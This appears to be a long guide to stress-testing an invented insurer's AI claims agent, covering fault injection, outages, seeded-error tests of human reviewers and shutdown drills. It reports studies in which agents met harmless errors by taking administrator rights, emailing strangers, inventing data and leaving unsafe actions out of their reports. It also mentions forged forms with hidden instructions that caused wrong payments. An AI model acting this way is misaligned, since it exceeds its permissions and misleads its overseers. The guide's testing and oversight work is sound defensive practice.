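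To imitate this fraudster, the insurer's human testers should see the outcome of each attempt, including the letter a real claimant would receive, and be free to reuse whatever works. A script that sends the same 300 forms regardless of the results cannot do this. The testers should record how many hours it took to get the first wrong payment and how much money they could take in the following day. If they find nothing, the insurer should report who tried and for how long, because 40 hours of work by a skilled attacker may be better evidence of security than 3,000 failed automated attempts.

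## Simulating errors and outages

A claims agent can go wrong without an attacker if a garage's website is down, the policy database returns half a record, or the model provider stops responding. Fault injection, the practice of causing such errors on purpose, grew out of work on software reliability. Around 2010, Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that switched off the company's own servers at random during working hours, so its engineers had to build a service that could survive the loss. Since 2006, Google has run company-wide drills in which staff respond to an imagined disaster, such as an earthquake that cuts off the head office. Tests of this kind mostly concern servers and networks, but a database that is running normally can still give an agent the wrong excess. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, argue that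 agents need a further kind of test because they have to interpret what their tools return.

### One fault at a time

The invented insurer's plan includes a test in which engineers drop 200 payment confirmations. It has seven steps:

1. State the normal behaviour. The agent pays each of 200 made-up claims once and records it as paid.
2. Choose one fault. The payment goes through, but the confirmation never arrives. The engineers also decide how long the fault lasts, since an agent that keeps retrying will get past a ten-second fault but not a permanent one.
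3. Limit its reach. The test runs in the sealed copy, affects only confirmations and ends automatically after an hour.
4. Inject it. A small program between the agent and the payment system discards the confirmations, and the engineers check that it did. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found that in 118 of their 2,100 test runs the agent never made the request that would have triggered the fault.
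5. Compare with a fault-free run. The agent processes the same 200 claims with confirmations working. If it pays three claims twice in both runs, the missing confirmations are not to blame.
6. Restore normal service. The engineers turn confirmations back on and watch for retries that were waiting in a queue.
7. Record the fault, the agent's actions and the difference between the two runs.

*AgentCheck* (2026) describes a tool that can help with the comparison. It changes one response the agent receives and holds the rest constant, then lets a developer repeat the same fault after a repair. One pair of runs may still differ by chance, so the insurer should repeat the comparison.

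The record should also show what the agent could have known, and when. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected faults such as an airline tool that reports a successful change to a booking when it hasn't changed anything. An agent can discover the error by looking up the booking, but it may do so too late or not at all. In 44 runs, agents relied on the false information and evidence against it eventually appeared. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in only 17 of those runs.

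The difference affects how to fix the error. If the insurer's agent tells a customer "we have paid you" without looking at the list of payments, a rule that makes it look first may be enough. If it looked, found no payment and still told the customer it had paid, that rule will not help.

### Unsafe reactions to harmless errors

An agent that meets an ordinary error may respond with unsafe or harmful behaviour, even with no attacker present. Jha and colleagues call this an accidental meltdown and measured how often it happens.

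The researchers gave agents simple office tasks inside a "noisy container", an isolated software environment. Their code intercepted the agent's requests to the operating system and the network, and could return whichever of seven errors they chose when the agent asked for a particular file or page.

| Task | Injected error | Main-study runs with unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse an online file | The website refuses, citing too many requests | 92% |
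| Read a value from a protected file | Only an administrator may open the file | 89% |
| Summarise a file | The file does not exist | 81% |
| Summarise a file | The agent lacks permission to open it | 80% |
| Analyse a file on a named researcher's site | Page not found | 70% |
| Report details from a web page | Part of the page is missing, including some of those details | 14% |
| Run a script | Software that the script needs is missing | 11% |

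The main study covered four agent systems (OpenAI's Codex, Magentic-One, HAL Generalist Agent and Claw Code) and eight models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. GPT-5 ran on all four systems, and the other models each ran on one or two. The study paired each error with an error-free version of the same task. A smaller pilot tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Opus 4.8 model.

To decide what counted as unsafe, Jha and colleagues had a language model search the GPT-5 runs for suspicious actions. Human experts then sorted these into 13 behaviours in five groups: searching far beyond the task, giving misleading reports, contacting outsiders, weakening security, and opening or revealing private information. Another AI grader applied the list to every run. It rated each behaviour's severity as low, medium or high, noted whether the agent had only planned it or carried it out, and checked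 whether the agent's final message disclosed it.

Of 2,000 runs with an injected error, 1,297 contained at least one behaviour of medium or high severity, and those runs averaged two each. The agents' final messages left out about half of these behaviours, including 41% of those the agents had carried out successfully. In 406 successful runs without an error, the grader found one medium-severity behaviour and none of high severity, so the likely cause is the errors rather than the tasks.

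In one run, a website kept blocking an agent's requests for a data file. The agent tried archives, search engines and an outside proxy, then found the site owner's résumé and used the email address in it to ask for the data. In another run, the file was missing, so the agent fetched a Google search page instead, treated the page's code as the data and reported a successful analysis. If an insurer's agent tried to get an invoice from a garage's website and received an error page, it could make the same mistake and invent the invoice.

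More reasoning did not help GPT-5, which had meltdowns at every effort setting. Some kinds, such as taking administrator rights, generally became more common as effort rose. Limiting the number of steps is not a good solution either. A ten-step limit would have prevented 20% of the meltdowns but also stopped 11% of the successful error-free runs. A five-step limit would have prevented 50% of the meltdowns and stopped 35% of those runs.

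Generating all the runs cost about $1,250, and developing and applying the list of behaviours cost another $141. At GPT-5's average of $0.45 a run, the invented insurer could test its agent in 500 runs with simulated faults for $225, although building the test copy would cost far more.

### How far to trust the 65%

The 65% depends largely on which errors the researchers chose, because the rates vary so much between errors, so it doesn't estimate how often agents misbehave at work. With only the last two errors in the table, the total would have been about one run in eight. The uneven number of runs per error matters less. Page-not-found errors made up 840 of the 1,920 runs in the main study, but giving every error equal weight would still produce 62%.

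Codex, Claw Code and Claude Code could use every file and command in the container, and in the permission test the agent could become an administrator without a password. One agent did so and printed the machine's settings, which exposed the value it was looking for and the researchers' OpenAI key. Jha and colleagues argue that many people run agents with this much access. The insurer's agent could not do this because it has no command line, but it could email a stranger.

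Some of the listed behaviour is also debatable. Advising a user to loosen a file's permissions counts, and so can searching widely for another copy of a missing web page, which some users would welcome. The AI grader matched the experts on 96.5% of behaviour labels and 89% of severity labels. But when a second model graded 150 runs, it agreed with the first on whether a meltdown had occurred in only 82% of them. The true total could therefore be several points higher or lower, though grading errors are very unlikely to explain the gap between the runs with errors and those without.

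The pilot covered four of the seven errors in 80 runs. Opus 4.8 behaved unsafely in 53 of them, or 66%. Models in the main study averaged 83% on the same four errors, so Opus 4.8 may have done somewhat better, even though half its runs used a mode that pushes the agent to persist until it reaches its goal. It also left a smaller share of its unsafe behaviours out of its reports (32%). Eighty runs are too few to confirm that it did better, and they can't show how newer models such as Opus 5.5 would behave.

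### Errors that look like good data

When a request is refused, the agent at least has a sign that something is wrong. Kaynar and colleagues exposed four agents to nine kinds of fault and graded their final answers against known correct ones. The agents were built on Llama, DeepSeek and Claude Haiku models. They recovered in 19% to 68% of runs, depending on the model, and stated a wrong answer as fact in 6% to 26%.

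Cut-off data caused the most trouble. When a tool returned a plausible fragment of the data, agents gave a confident wrong answer in 38% of runs. One agent added up half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. When the system denied permission outright, agents admitted failure or gave no answer in 78% of runs.

Jha and colleagues found far less trouble with partial data, at 14%, but their agents were looking for details that were visibly absent, and the study counted a wider range of bad conduct. An insurer should test both obvious and hidden gaps. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, removing an agent's written reasoning raised the rate of confident wrong answers from 17% to 26%. Together, the two studies suggest that some reasoning may help an agent notice bad data, but more of it may also help the agent get around a refusal.

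Telling agents never to invent a value reduced wrong answers overall but not on cut-off data, because the instruction does not help an agent that has not detected the gap. Adding a supervising model and programs that compared the agent's answers with its data lowered the rate of wrong answers on cut-off data only from 38% to 32%. A total based on half the rows still matches the rows the agent received, so the insurer needs a check that does not depend on them. Its database could send the number of items on each invoice separately, and the payment system could block payment when that number does not match the rows received.

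Kaynar and colleagues also found a weakness in AI grading that is relevant to *Agent Meltdowns*. Two AI judges agreed on the exact type of bad behaviour in only 67% of a sample of runs. They agreed in 94% when they only had to decide whether an answer was correct, made up or an honest failure. The insurer can avoid most of this problem by comparing the copied payment system's instructions with the correct payments.

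Iannillo and colleagues chose their mix of faults by classifying 57,240 discussions of problems and changes in public software projects that connect agents to tools. They tested three agent frameworks with two open models from OpenAI, one larger than the other. Faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model lost at least as large a share of its normal score as the smaller one. Because people mostly report faults that persist, the mix was harsher than what agents would face in an ordinary week. The agents still completed 88% to 97% of their tasks, depending on the model and framework, so a manager who counted only finished claims might hardly notice the drop in scores.

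### Losing the AI service

The agent keeps running in all these tests. The insurer also has to rehearse an outage, and recent ones have shown how many services can fail at once.

On 19 October 2025, a hidden defect in the system that manages internet addresses for Amazon's DynamoDB database caused a failure across the company's busiest cloud region. InfoQ (2025) reported that most services there were affected because many depend on that database. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the event lasted more than 14 hours. The invented insurer's agent and emergency claims screen share a cloud, so a similar failure could leave the insurer without either for more than three times its four-hour tolerance.

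Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, failed on 18 November. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2025), a change to a database's permissions doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare then sent to every machine in its network. The file fed a machine-learning model that judges whether a visitor is a person or a bot. It exceeded a limit in the software, which crashed. Engadget's *Cloudflare outage was not caused by a cyber attack* reported that Cloudflare at first suspected an attack.

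RiskTemplate, a company that sells risk-planning templates, reports in its guide *AI Operational Resilience* (2026) that the failure took down both ChatGPT and Claude for more than three hours. A firm that used one as its fallback for the other could have lost both. The firm might not have spotted this risk from a list of suppliers, because the failures were concentrated among customers who used the bot-detection feature. ThousandEyes, which monitors networks, observed that such a shared dependency becomes visible only when it fails.

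On the morning of 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT had outages that overlapped for more than an hour, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, blamed a failure at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "compute partners". Anthropic rents SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, as *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June. But Anthropic attributed its outage only to an infrastructure problem, and OpenAI blamed a routing error. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) found no public confirmation of a common cause. Competing AI companies can evidently share a data centre, but this case does not prove that sharing one caused Claude's outage.

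To simulate an outage, the insurer's engineers block the provider's address in the test copy. They then block everything that runs in the same cloud. Once both tests pass, they can cut the live agent's connection for half an hour on a quiet morning, with handlers ready to take over. Who should decide to stop an agent that is still running is a separate problem. Four other kinds of loss need different tests:

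- A changed model may produce worse answers without stopping. Three bugs intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the first complaints were hard to tell from normal variation. The insurer can run 100 fixed test claims every day. If a fault like the missing excess affected 2% of them at random, the set would catch it on a given day with 87% probability (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).
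- A provider may withdraw a model. In March 2026, OpenAI announced the end of its video generator Sora, giving software customers six months to leave. In an exercise, engineers get 60 days' notice on paper, run 500 old claims through a replacement and count the decisions that change.
- A rate limit caps the number of requests. If the provider halves the agent's allowance, the agent slows down. If a website with repair prices refuses further requests, the agent may look for a way around the limit, as most agents did in the *Agent Meltdowns* tests. The insurer should inject both.
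- Corrupted data defeats most fallbacks, since a second model or a person would read the same wrong policy. Engineers can alter 50 policies in the copy, then time how long staff take to find them, restore a clean version and list the claims paid in between.

Since its outage, Cloudflare has changed its systems to fall back on the last configuration known to work. Where that is impossible, its engineers have decided in advance whether a broken component should let traffic through or block it. If the insurer's fraud check stops working, the agent can likewise pay claims without it or hold them all, and managers should decide which before running a test.

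### Comparing fallbacks

A fallback that nobody has tried is only an assumption.

| Fallback | Likely time to start | What could disable it too | What the insurer must rehearse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second AI provider | Seconds to minutes | A shared cloud or network, or a rush of other customers | A full day's claims, using the real tools and payment limits |
| Simpler rules | Minutes to hours | Loss of the policy database or payment system | A month of old claims, with a count of wrong payments |
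| People | Hours | Loss of the claims screen, or too few trained staff | Logging in, finding urgent claims and keeping up the pace for a whole shift |

In theory, switching to a second provider preserves the most capacity. But the replacement model may respond differently to the insurer's instructions, and other companies' customers may switch to the same provider at the same time. ITPro reported that on 3 September some people on X guessed that displaced Claude and Grok users had overloaded ChatGPT. OpenAI's routing error could also explain ChatGPT's problems, so the case is weak evidence that one provider's outage can overload another. The insurer should still ask the second provider to guarantee capacity in writing and then test that capacity at full load.

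Simple rules can do less but are easier to check. The insurer might automatically pay any claim under £300 from a customer with a valid policy and no other claim that year. Its engineers can run the rules on last month's claims and find out within an hour how many would have been paid wrongly. The rules need no language model, so they would keep working if the AI provider became unavailable, though not if the cloud they run in did.

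People can handle disputes and odd cases that the rules cannot, but they are slow. The insurer needs to know how many claims its staff can settle in a day, and a one-hour drill with the best handlers will overstate that number.

### A two-day outage

Suppose the insurer's only provider fails for two days. Staff raise their output from 600 claims a day to 1,000 by working overtime and borrowing colleagues. But 4,000 claims arrive each day, so the backlog grows by 3,000 a day and reaches 6,000 by the time the agent returns.

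The agent and staff together then settle 4,800 claims a day. Since 4,000 new ones arrive each day, the queue shrinks by 800 a day, and clearing it takes 7.5 days (6,000 ÷ 800). A two-day outage therefore disrupts the insurer for 9.5 days. Each further day without the agent would add 3.75 days of recovery.

The estimate depends on the spare capacity afterwards. To reach 4,800, staff must keep settling 1,000 claims a day, and the agent must settle 3,800, which is 400 more than usual. Small changes have large effects:

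| What happens | Claims waiting after two days | Daily reduction afterwards | Days to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 6,000 | 800 | 7.5 |
| A rate limit holds the agent to 3,600 claims a day | 6,000 | 600 | 10 |
| Staff return to 600 claims a day | 6,000 | 400 | 15 |
| Simple rules pay another 1,000 claims a day during the outage | 4,000 | 800 | 5 |

The insurer's stated impact tolerance is four hours without payments on urgent claims, of which about 500 arrive each day. Staff can settle about 1,000 claims a day, so the insurer can stay within its tolerance throughout the outage if they start in time and handle urgent claims first. If they took claims in order of arrival, they would reach only one in four, and about 375 urgent claims a day would go unpaid. If the agent normally identifies urgent claims, the insurer also needs another way to do so, such as a box on the claim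 form for customers who have nowhere to live.

The tolerance sets no limit for the other 3,500 daily claims. When managers accepted a growing backlog, they may not have pictured one lasting over a week. They could add a second tolerance, that no valid claim should wait more than five days because of an outage. Whether the insurer meets it depends on the order in which the agent processes claims once it is running again. If it still handles urgent claims first and then the rest from oldest to newest, the longest wait is about 41 hours. If it settles each day's new claims first and uses only its spare capacity on the backlog, some customers wait seven and a half days.

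Reconnecting the agent also brings back the risk of double payment. Staff settle 2,000 claims by hand during the outage. If their records do not reach the agent and it pays one in five of those claims again, at an average of £300, the insurer loses £120,000 and exceeds its £100,000 tolerance for wrong payments. Before the insurer relies on manual settlement, engineers should settle 50 claims by hand in the test copy, reconnect the agent and check that it pays none of them again.

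## Testing human supervision and shutdown

Two of the invented insurer's safeguards against wrong payments depend on people. Handlers check about 200 of the agent's payments a day, and somebody can switch the agent off. Many companies have similar arrangements. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate their work.

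It is easy to confirm that such safeguards exist. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), which discusses future enforcement of the EU's AI Act, contrasts checklists with experiments that measure whether supervision works. The insurer would pass a checklist because it employs handlers and has a stop button, but it would need an experiment to learn whether the handlers notice mistakes and whether pressing the button stops payments.

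### Mixing errors into ordinary work

Airports have tested human reviewers with seeded errors for years. Software projects a picture of a gun, knife or bomb onto the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener raises the alarm. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Screeners knew about the tests, but not which images had been altered. When a screener pressed the button, the system immediately showed whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener had to examine the bag again without it.

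Screeners who caught more projected items were also more likely to catch the real items testers tried to smuggle past them. But they caught a larger share of the projected items than of the smuggled ones, so catching 90% of projected items does not mean a screener would stop 90% of real threats.

At the insurer, an engineer who does not review claims can invent some, attach wrong payments to them and feed them into the handlers' queue, keeping a list that the handlers cannot see. Several details affect the result:

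- People miss rare targets more often than common ones. The airport projected items onto 2.9% of bags. If one payment in ten is wrong, handlers will probably look more alert than they are on a normal day.
- The errors have to vary. The airport's scores rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had improved or had come to recognise the pictures. Handlers who learn that every seeded overpayment is exactly 10% will soon catch them all.
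- Handlers should have their normal workload. In a study of AI advice in pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), time pressure made people rely more on the AI.
- They should also use their normal screen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. If the insurer's handlers can approve a payment with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, the test should keep the form.

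### Why one rate is not enough

A handler who rejects every payment will catch every error, so the insurer has to count the correct payments that handlers reject as well as the errors they catch.

| Errors caught | Correct payments rejected | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Few | Handlers trust the agent too much |
| Many | Many | Handlers trust it too little |
| Few | Many | Handlers cannot tell right from wrong, perhaps because they lack information |
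| Many | Few | Handlers' trust matches the agent's behaviour |

The airport data lack the second rate because the system recorded only a total of rejected bags, many of which contained forbidden liquids. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured both rates in *EduPanel*. They replaced some of an AI's ratings of educational videos with wrong ones, then showed the ratings to 12 people with teaching experience. They warned the participants that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors. Participants disagreed with the 26 planted ratings 44% of the time and with correct ones 10% of the time, so they could partly tell the two apart but missed most of the errors.

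Participants seldom acted when they disagreed. They had rated the videos themselves beforehand, and they changed their own score in 21% of cases after seeing a planted rating and in 17% after a correct one. The insurer should therefore count an error as caught only if the handler stops or corrects the payment. It should also report large and small overpayments separately, because participants caught 55% of ratings that were off by four points on the five-point scale but only 29% of those off by two.

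The third measurement is time per item. A handler who approves a payment in ten seconds has probably not opened the policy. Time per item also shows how much work careful review takes, and a small difference between AI systems can greatly change that amount. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same level of reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

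### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

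The AI in that experiment was simulated, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, so the result does not show how radiologists would respond to a tool they use every day. More recent trials have used real language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each diagnosed six fictional cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases for half the doctors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95% interval of 8 to 20. About 70% of each group chose to use the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

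A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 doctors. All could see advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was wrong in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's general accuracy score and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on the outputs of three other models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be small.

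An insurer's handlers, however, check work that an agent has already finished. In the closest experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent through six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's program passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the program was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Better programmers fixed more defects, but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

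In two other tasks the checks failed visibly, which seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but an insurer probably should not test its handlers just after an incident and assume the result will last. Immediate feedback on each seeded error could also make handlers more careful for a while. That may be good training, but an insurer that wants to measure normal attention should wait until the end of the test to tell handlers how they did.

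The insurer needs to test how accurately its handlers catch the AI's errors, because they can be confident without being accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. The insurer also can't rely on an error rate measured in another group, because rates can differ between groups. In an experiment with easy identification tasks in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the estimated chance of following wrong AI advice was 8.3% for cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 18.2% for the general public.

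Automation bias can also make people reject something that is fine. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an AI marked harmless features in brain scans as possible aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. The most experienced readers did not change their ratings. An insurer's AI agent can make the same kind of mistake by flagging an honest customer as a fraud, so the insurer should seed wrong refusals as well as wrong payments.

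### Consent, removal and blame

A seeded-error test deceives employees about particular items, so they should agree to being tested beforehand. The insurer tells handlers that some claims in the coming months will be tests, and explains why, what it will record and who will see the results. It does not tell them which claims are tests or when they will appear. Because employees may find it hard to refuse a manager, the insurer should discuss the plan with their representatives and let individuals withdraw without giving a reason.

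No seeded error may reach a customer. The insurer uses invented claims whose payments go to the copy of the payment system, and a gate in the real system blocks their reference numbers. Within the day, an engineer checks that all the seeded items have left the queue, including those handlers approved. If the insurer alters real claims instead, it has to pay the correct amounts on time during the test. Handlers also need extra time, because real claims should not wait while they examine false ones.

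The insurer should not punish or reward individuals for their scores, because doing so would damage trust and each score is based on too few errors. Buser and colleagues found that an airport needed roughly 100 projections per screener for a first indication of who performs better, and more than 200 on average before the scores were reliable enough to have consequences for an individual. If five handlers share 20 seeded errors, each sees about four. A handler who fears punishment can also easily protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful.

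### Eleven errors out of twenty

Suppose the handlers review 200 outputs, 20 of which contain a seeded overpayment of about 10%. They catch 11 of the 20 errors (55%) and wrongly reject nine of the 180 correct outputs (5%). If they had caught 11 errors by rejecting outputs at random, they would also have rejected about 99 correct ones. They can evidently distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones to some extent, but they approve too many outputs.

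With only 20 errors, luck could have moved the catch rate a long way. Wilson's formula gives a range of plausible values for a proportion, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of errors and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 11 out of 20, this comes to (0.646 ± 0.238) ÷ 1.192, or roughly 34% to 74%.

This range is precise enough to show that managers should not rely on review alone to justify the agent's £2,000 limit, because even at the top of it handlers would miss a quarter of these overpayments. Managers can lower the limit or add an automatic check before payment without waiting for more data. The test is too small to show whether a new screen has raised the catch rate from 55% to 65%. Even with 100 seeded errors and the same catch rate, the interval would run from 45% to 64%. The true rate may also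 be lower on an ordinary day, when errors are rarer than the one in ten outputs in the test. Spreading the 20 errors over five days, or 1,000 outputs, would reduce the share of wrong outputs to a more realistic 2%.

The managers also need to consider that the handlers check only 200 of the agent's 3,400 daily payments, about 6%. At a catch rate of 55%, the handlers would find only about 3% of all wrong payments, and they cannot prevent even those if they see them only after the bank has sent them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly notes that an approval request made after an irreversible action is only a notification.

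A daily sample can still work as an alarm if somebody reports the problem. Suppose the missing-excess fault from the tabletop exercise affects 2% of payments, and handlers catch 55% of those they see. The chance that they miss every one in a day's sample is 11% (0.989²⁰⁰), or between 5% and 26% across the Wilson interval. In the insurer's test plan, the assumption about handlers fails if nobody reports the pattern within a day. It could fail even if handlers catch more than half of the errors, because five handlers could correct two or three overpayments each, take each for an isolated slip and tell no one.

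### How fast organisations think they can stop

Once somebody reports a problem, the insurer may have to stop the agent, and many organisations don't know how long that would take. ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who audit, govern and secure computer systems, surveyed more than 3,400 people in these fields worldwide. When asked how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident, 56% did not know, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes and 7% said it would take longer. ISACA (2026) separately reported that among 681 European respondents, who answered in February 2026, 59% did not know and 21% said within half an hour.

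In ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12% of all respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. Since 32% expected to be able to stop a system within an hour, at least 20% expected this without reporting regular tests of such a process.

These answers are self-reported. An auditor who answers "don't know" may work for a company whose engineers could stop the system in a minute. Someone who answers "within 60 minutes" may be thinking only of the time it takes to press a button, and may have a simple chatbot in mind. The survey also covers people in particular professions, who may not be representative of organisations that use AI. It is weak evidence about how long a stop takes, though it is good evidence that many of those responsible for control have no figure to rely on.

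### A shutdown drill

The insurer can get its own figure from a drill. It practises in the sealed copy first, then stops the live agent on a quiet night. Staff know that a drill will happen that month but not when. An observer gives a night handler a made-up report of a claim paid twice, and a recorder notes five times:

| Moment | Time | How the recorder recognises it |
|---|---|---|
| First sign | 3.00 a.m. | The handler receives the report |
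| Declaration | 3.35 | Somebody calls it an incident and starts the response plan |
| Order | 3.50 | A person with the authority says to stop the agent |
| Actual stop | 4.40 | The last payment instruction leaves |
| Working fallback | 7.10 | Staff are settling urgent claims at the required pace |

The engineer pressed the button at 3.55, and her screen showed that the agent had stopped. It took no new claims after that, so customers waited three and a quarter hours for the fallback, within the four-hour tolerance. But payments kept going out for another 45 minutes, until 4.40. If the agent had really been paying every claim twice, the insurer would have lost £42,500 an hour, or about £71,000 between 3.00 and 4.40. A recorder who stopped the clock at 3.55 would have put the loss at £39,000. If the fault had begun 45 minutes before anyone noticed, the loss would have exceeded the £100,000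 tolerance.

Several things could explain those 45 minutes. A scheduled job may send payments that the agent queued earlier. A sub-agent, which the first agent starts to do part of a task, may carry on alone. Any program that holds the agent's stored credentials, such as its key to the payment system, can still use them. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued at a workshop in May 2026 that containing an agent means limiting what it has authority to do, not just isolating part of a network (abstract in NIST, 2026). Saul likewise found that the teams that responded fastest had already planned how to manage software accounts and keys.

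The insurer's engineer keeps a list of every account, key, scheduled job and sub-agent connected to the claims agent. During the drill she cancels the keys, then tries each one to check that the payment system refuses it. She uses the payment system's records to find out when payments stopped, because agents sometimes misreport their work.

A stop can also leave claims half finished. The agent may have paid a customer without recording it, or promised a payment it never sent. If nothing urgent is wrong, the engineer can let it finish its current claims and take no new ones. If it is paying the wrong accounts, she has to stop it at once and repair the records afterwards. The drill should include both kinds of stop, and staff should count the unfinished claims each one leaves.

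Some drills should start with something that looks suspicious but is harmless, such as two payments to the same customer for two different claims. If every drill ends in a shutdown, staff learn to stop the agent whenever anything looks odd. An unnecessary stop is an error, like a wrongly rejected payment, so the insurer should record needless stops as well as delayed ones.

### A containment plan for the following weeks

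Staff may still not know what went wrong when the drill's time runs out, so they need the short-term containment plan that Brennen recommends while they investigate. In some cases nobody will find a single cause. Microsoft notes that bad behaviour can emerge from a combination of training data, later adjustments to the model, the user's situation and the documents the system retrieves. It advises organisations not to delay their response until they are certain of the cause.

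At the insurer, the backlog would reach 63,000 claims after three weeks without the agent, even with staff working overtime. The containment plan therefore needs options between running normally and stopping completely. Brennen's list of topics for an incident policy includes guidance on when to keep watching a system and when to intervene. The insurer turns this into three levels:

| Level | When it applies | What changes | Who may order it |
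|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | One odd payment | Handlers check similar payments first | Any handler |
| Restrict | Two similar wrong payments | The agent prepares payments of that kind, but a handler must release them | The night engineer |
| Stop | Repeated payments, or money going to wrong accounts | The engineer cancels the agent's keys, and staff settle urgent claims | The night engineer or the head of claims |

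The plan also names who preserves the logs and sets a daily time for managers to review the level. A drill can test the middle level by requiring handlers to release payments for a whole shift. If 500 claims a day fall under the restriction and each takes three minutes, the insurer needs 25 hours of handlers' time a day, which it may not have.

### Restarting safely

One engineer may stop the agent, but the insurer requires two people who are not responsible for sales to approve a restart. Before they sign, staff compare the bank's records with the claims database, clear old instructions from the queue and enter every claim that people settled by hand. The engineer issues new keys. If the agent saves notes between claims, she restores a version from before the fault, because the notes may contain the error or hidden instruction that caused it.

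The agent then returns to real claims as it did after its first tests, with handlers releasing each payment at the start. If that goes well, the insurer raises the number of claims in steps over the next day or two. The engineer tries the stop button again at the first step, while only a few payments are in progress, because the repair may have added a job or key missing from her list.

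## Recording, repairing and retesting

After its exercises, the invented insurer has a decision log, several sets of drill times and observers' notes. To turn a note such as "payments carried on after the stop" into a finding, the insurer adds the evidence, the conditions needed to reproduce the problem, the harm it would do in real work and how likely that harm is. The conditions include the model version and the agent's instructions, tools and permissions, because an engineer who tests a different version may not see the problem. The insurer then names one owner, a deadline and the retest that would close the finding. It writes the retest before the repair begins so that the owner cannot choose a test that the repair happens to pass.

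Findings go into the after-action report, which records what happened in an exercise, what it showed, and who must fix what by when. The US Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program's *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2020) is a template that any organisation can copy. Its users describe each problem without proposing a remedy, then analyse the cause. Remedies go into a separate improvement plan, with a contact person, a start date and a completion date. This separation is useful because a team that records the problem as "the agent needs a better filter" has already chosen a remedy, and may never consider lowering the agent's payment limit. The template has no column for a retest, so the insurer adds one.

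Evaluators also rate each capability on a four-level scale, from "performed without challenges" to "unable to be performed". A team must meet its objective to get any of the top three ratings. If staff take nine hours to restore urgent payments and the tolerance is four hours, they get the lowest rating, however well they worked.

*Using Training and Exercises for Improvement*, from the US disaster agency FEMA, tells planners to go over the results in meetings rather than file the two documents away. FEMA's *Improvement Plan (IP)* advises looking for what went wrong, not who is to blame. A handler who expects blame will not mention that she approved a payment without opening the policy.

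### A register of five findings

The first part of the insurer's register describes the problems. Two of them come from the drill and the seeded-error test. The others are new and come from the attack and the cloud and reconnection tests.

| Finding | Gap and cause | Evidence and conditions | Harm if real | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent obeys hidden instructions | Trust gap: model | 30 of 200 forged forms led to a wrong payment in the sealed copy | Up to £2,000 a form, so 50 payments use up the £100,000 tolerance | High: anyone can send a form |
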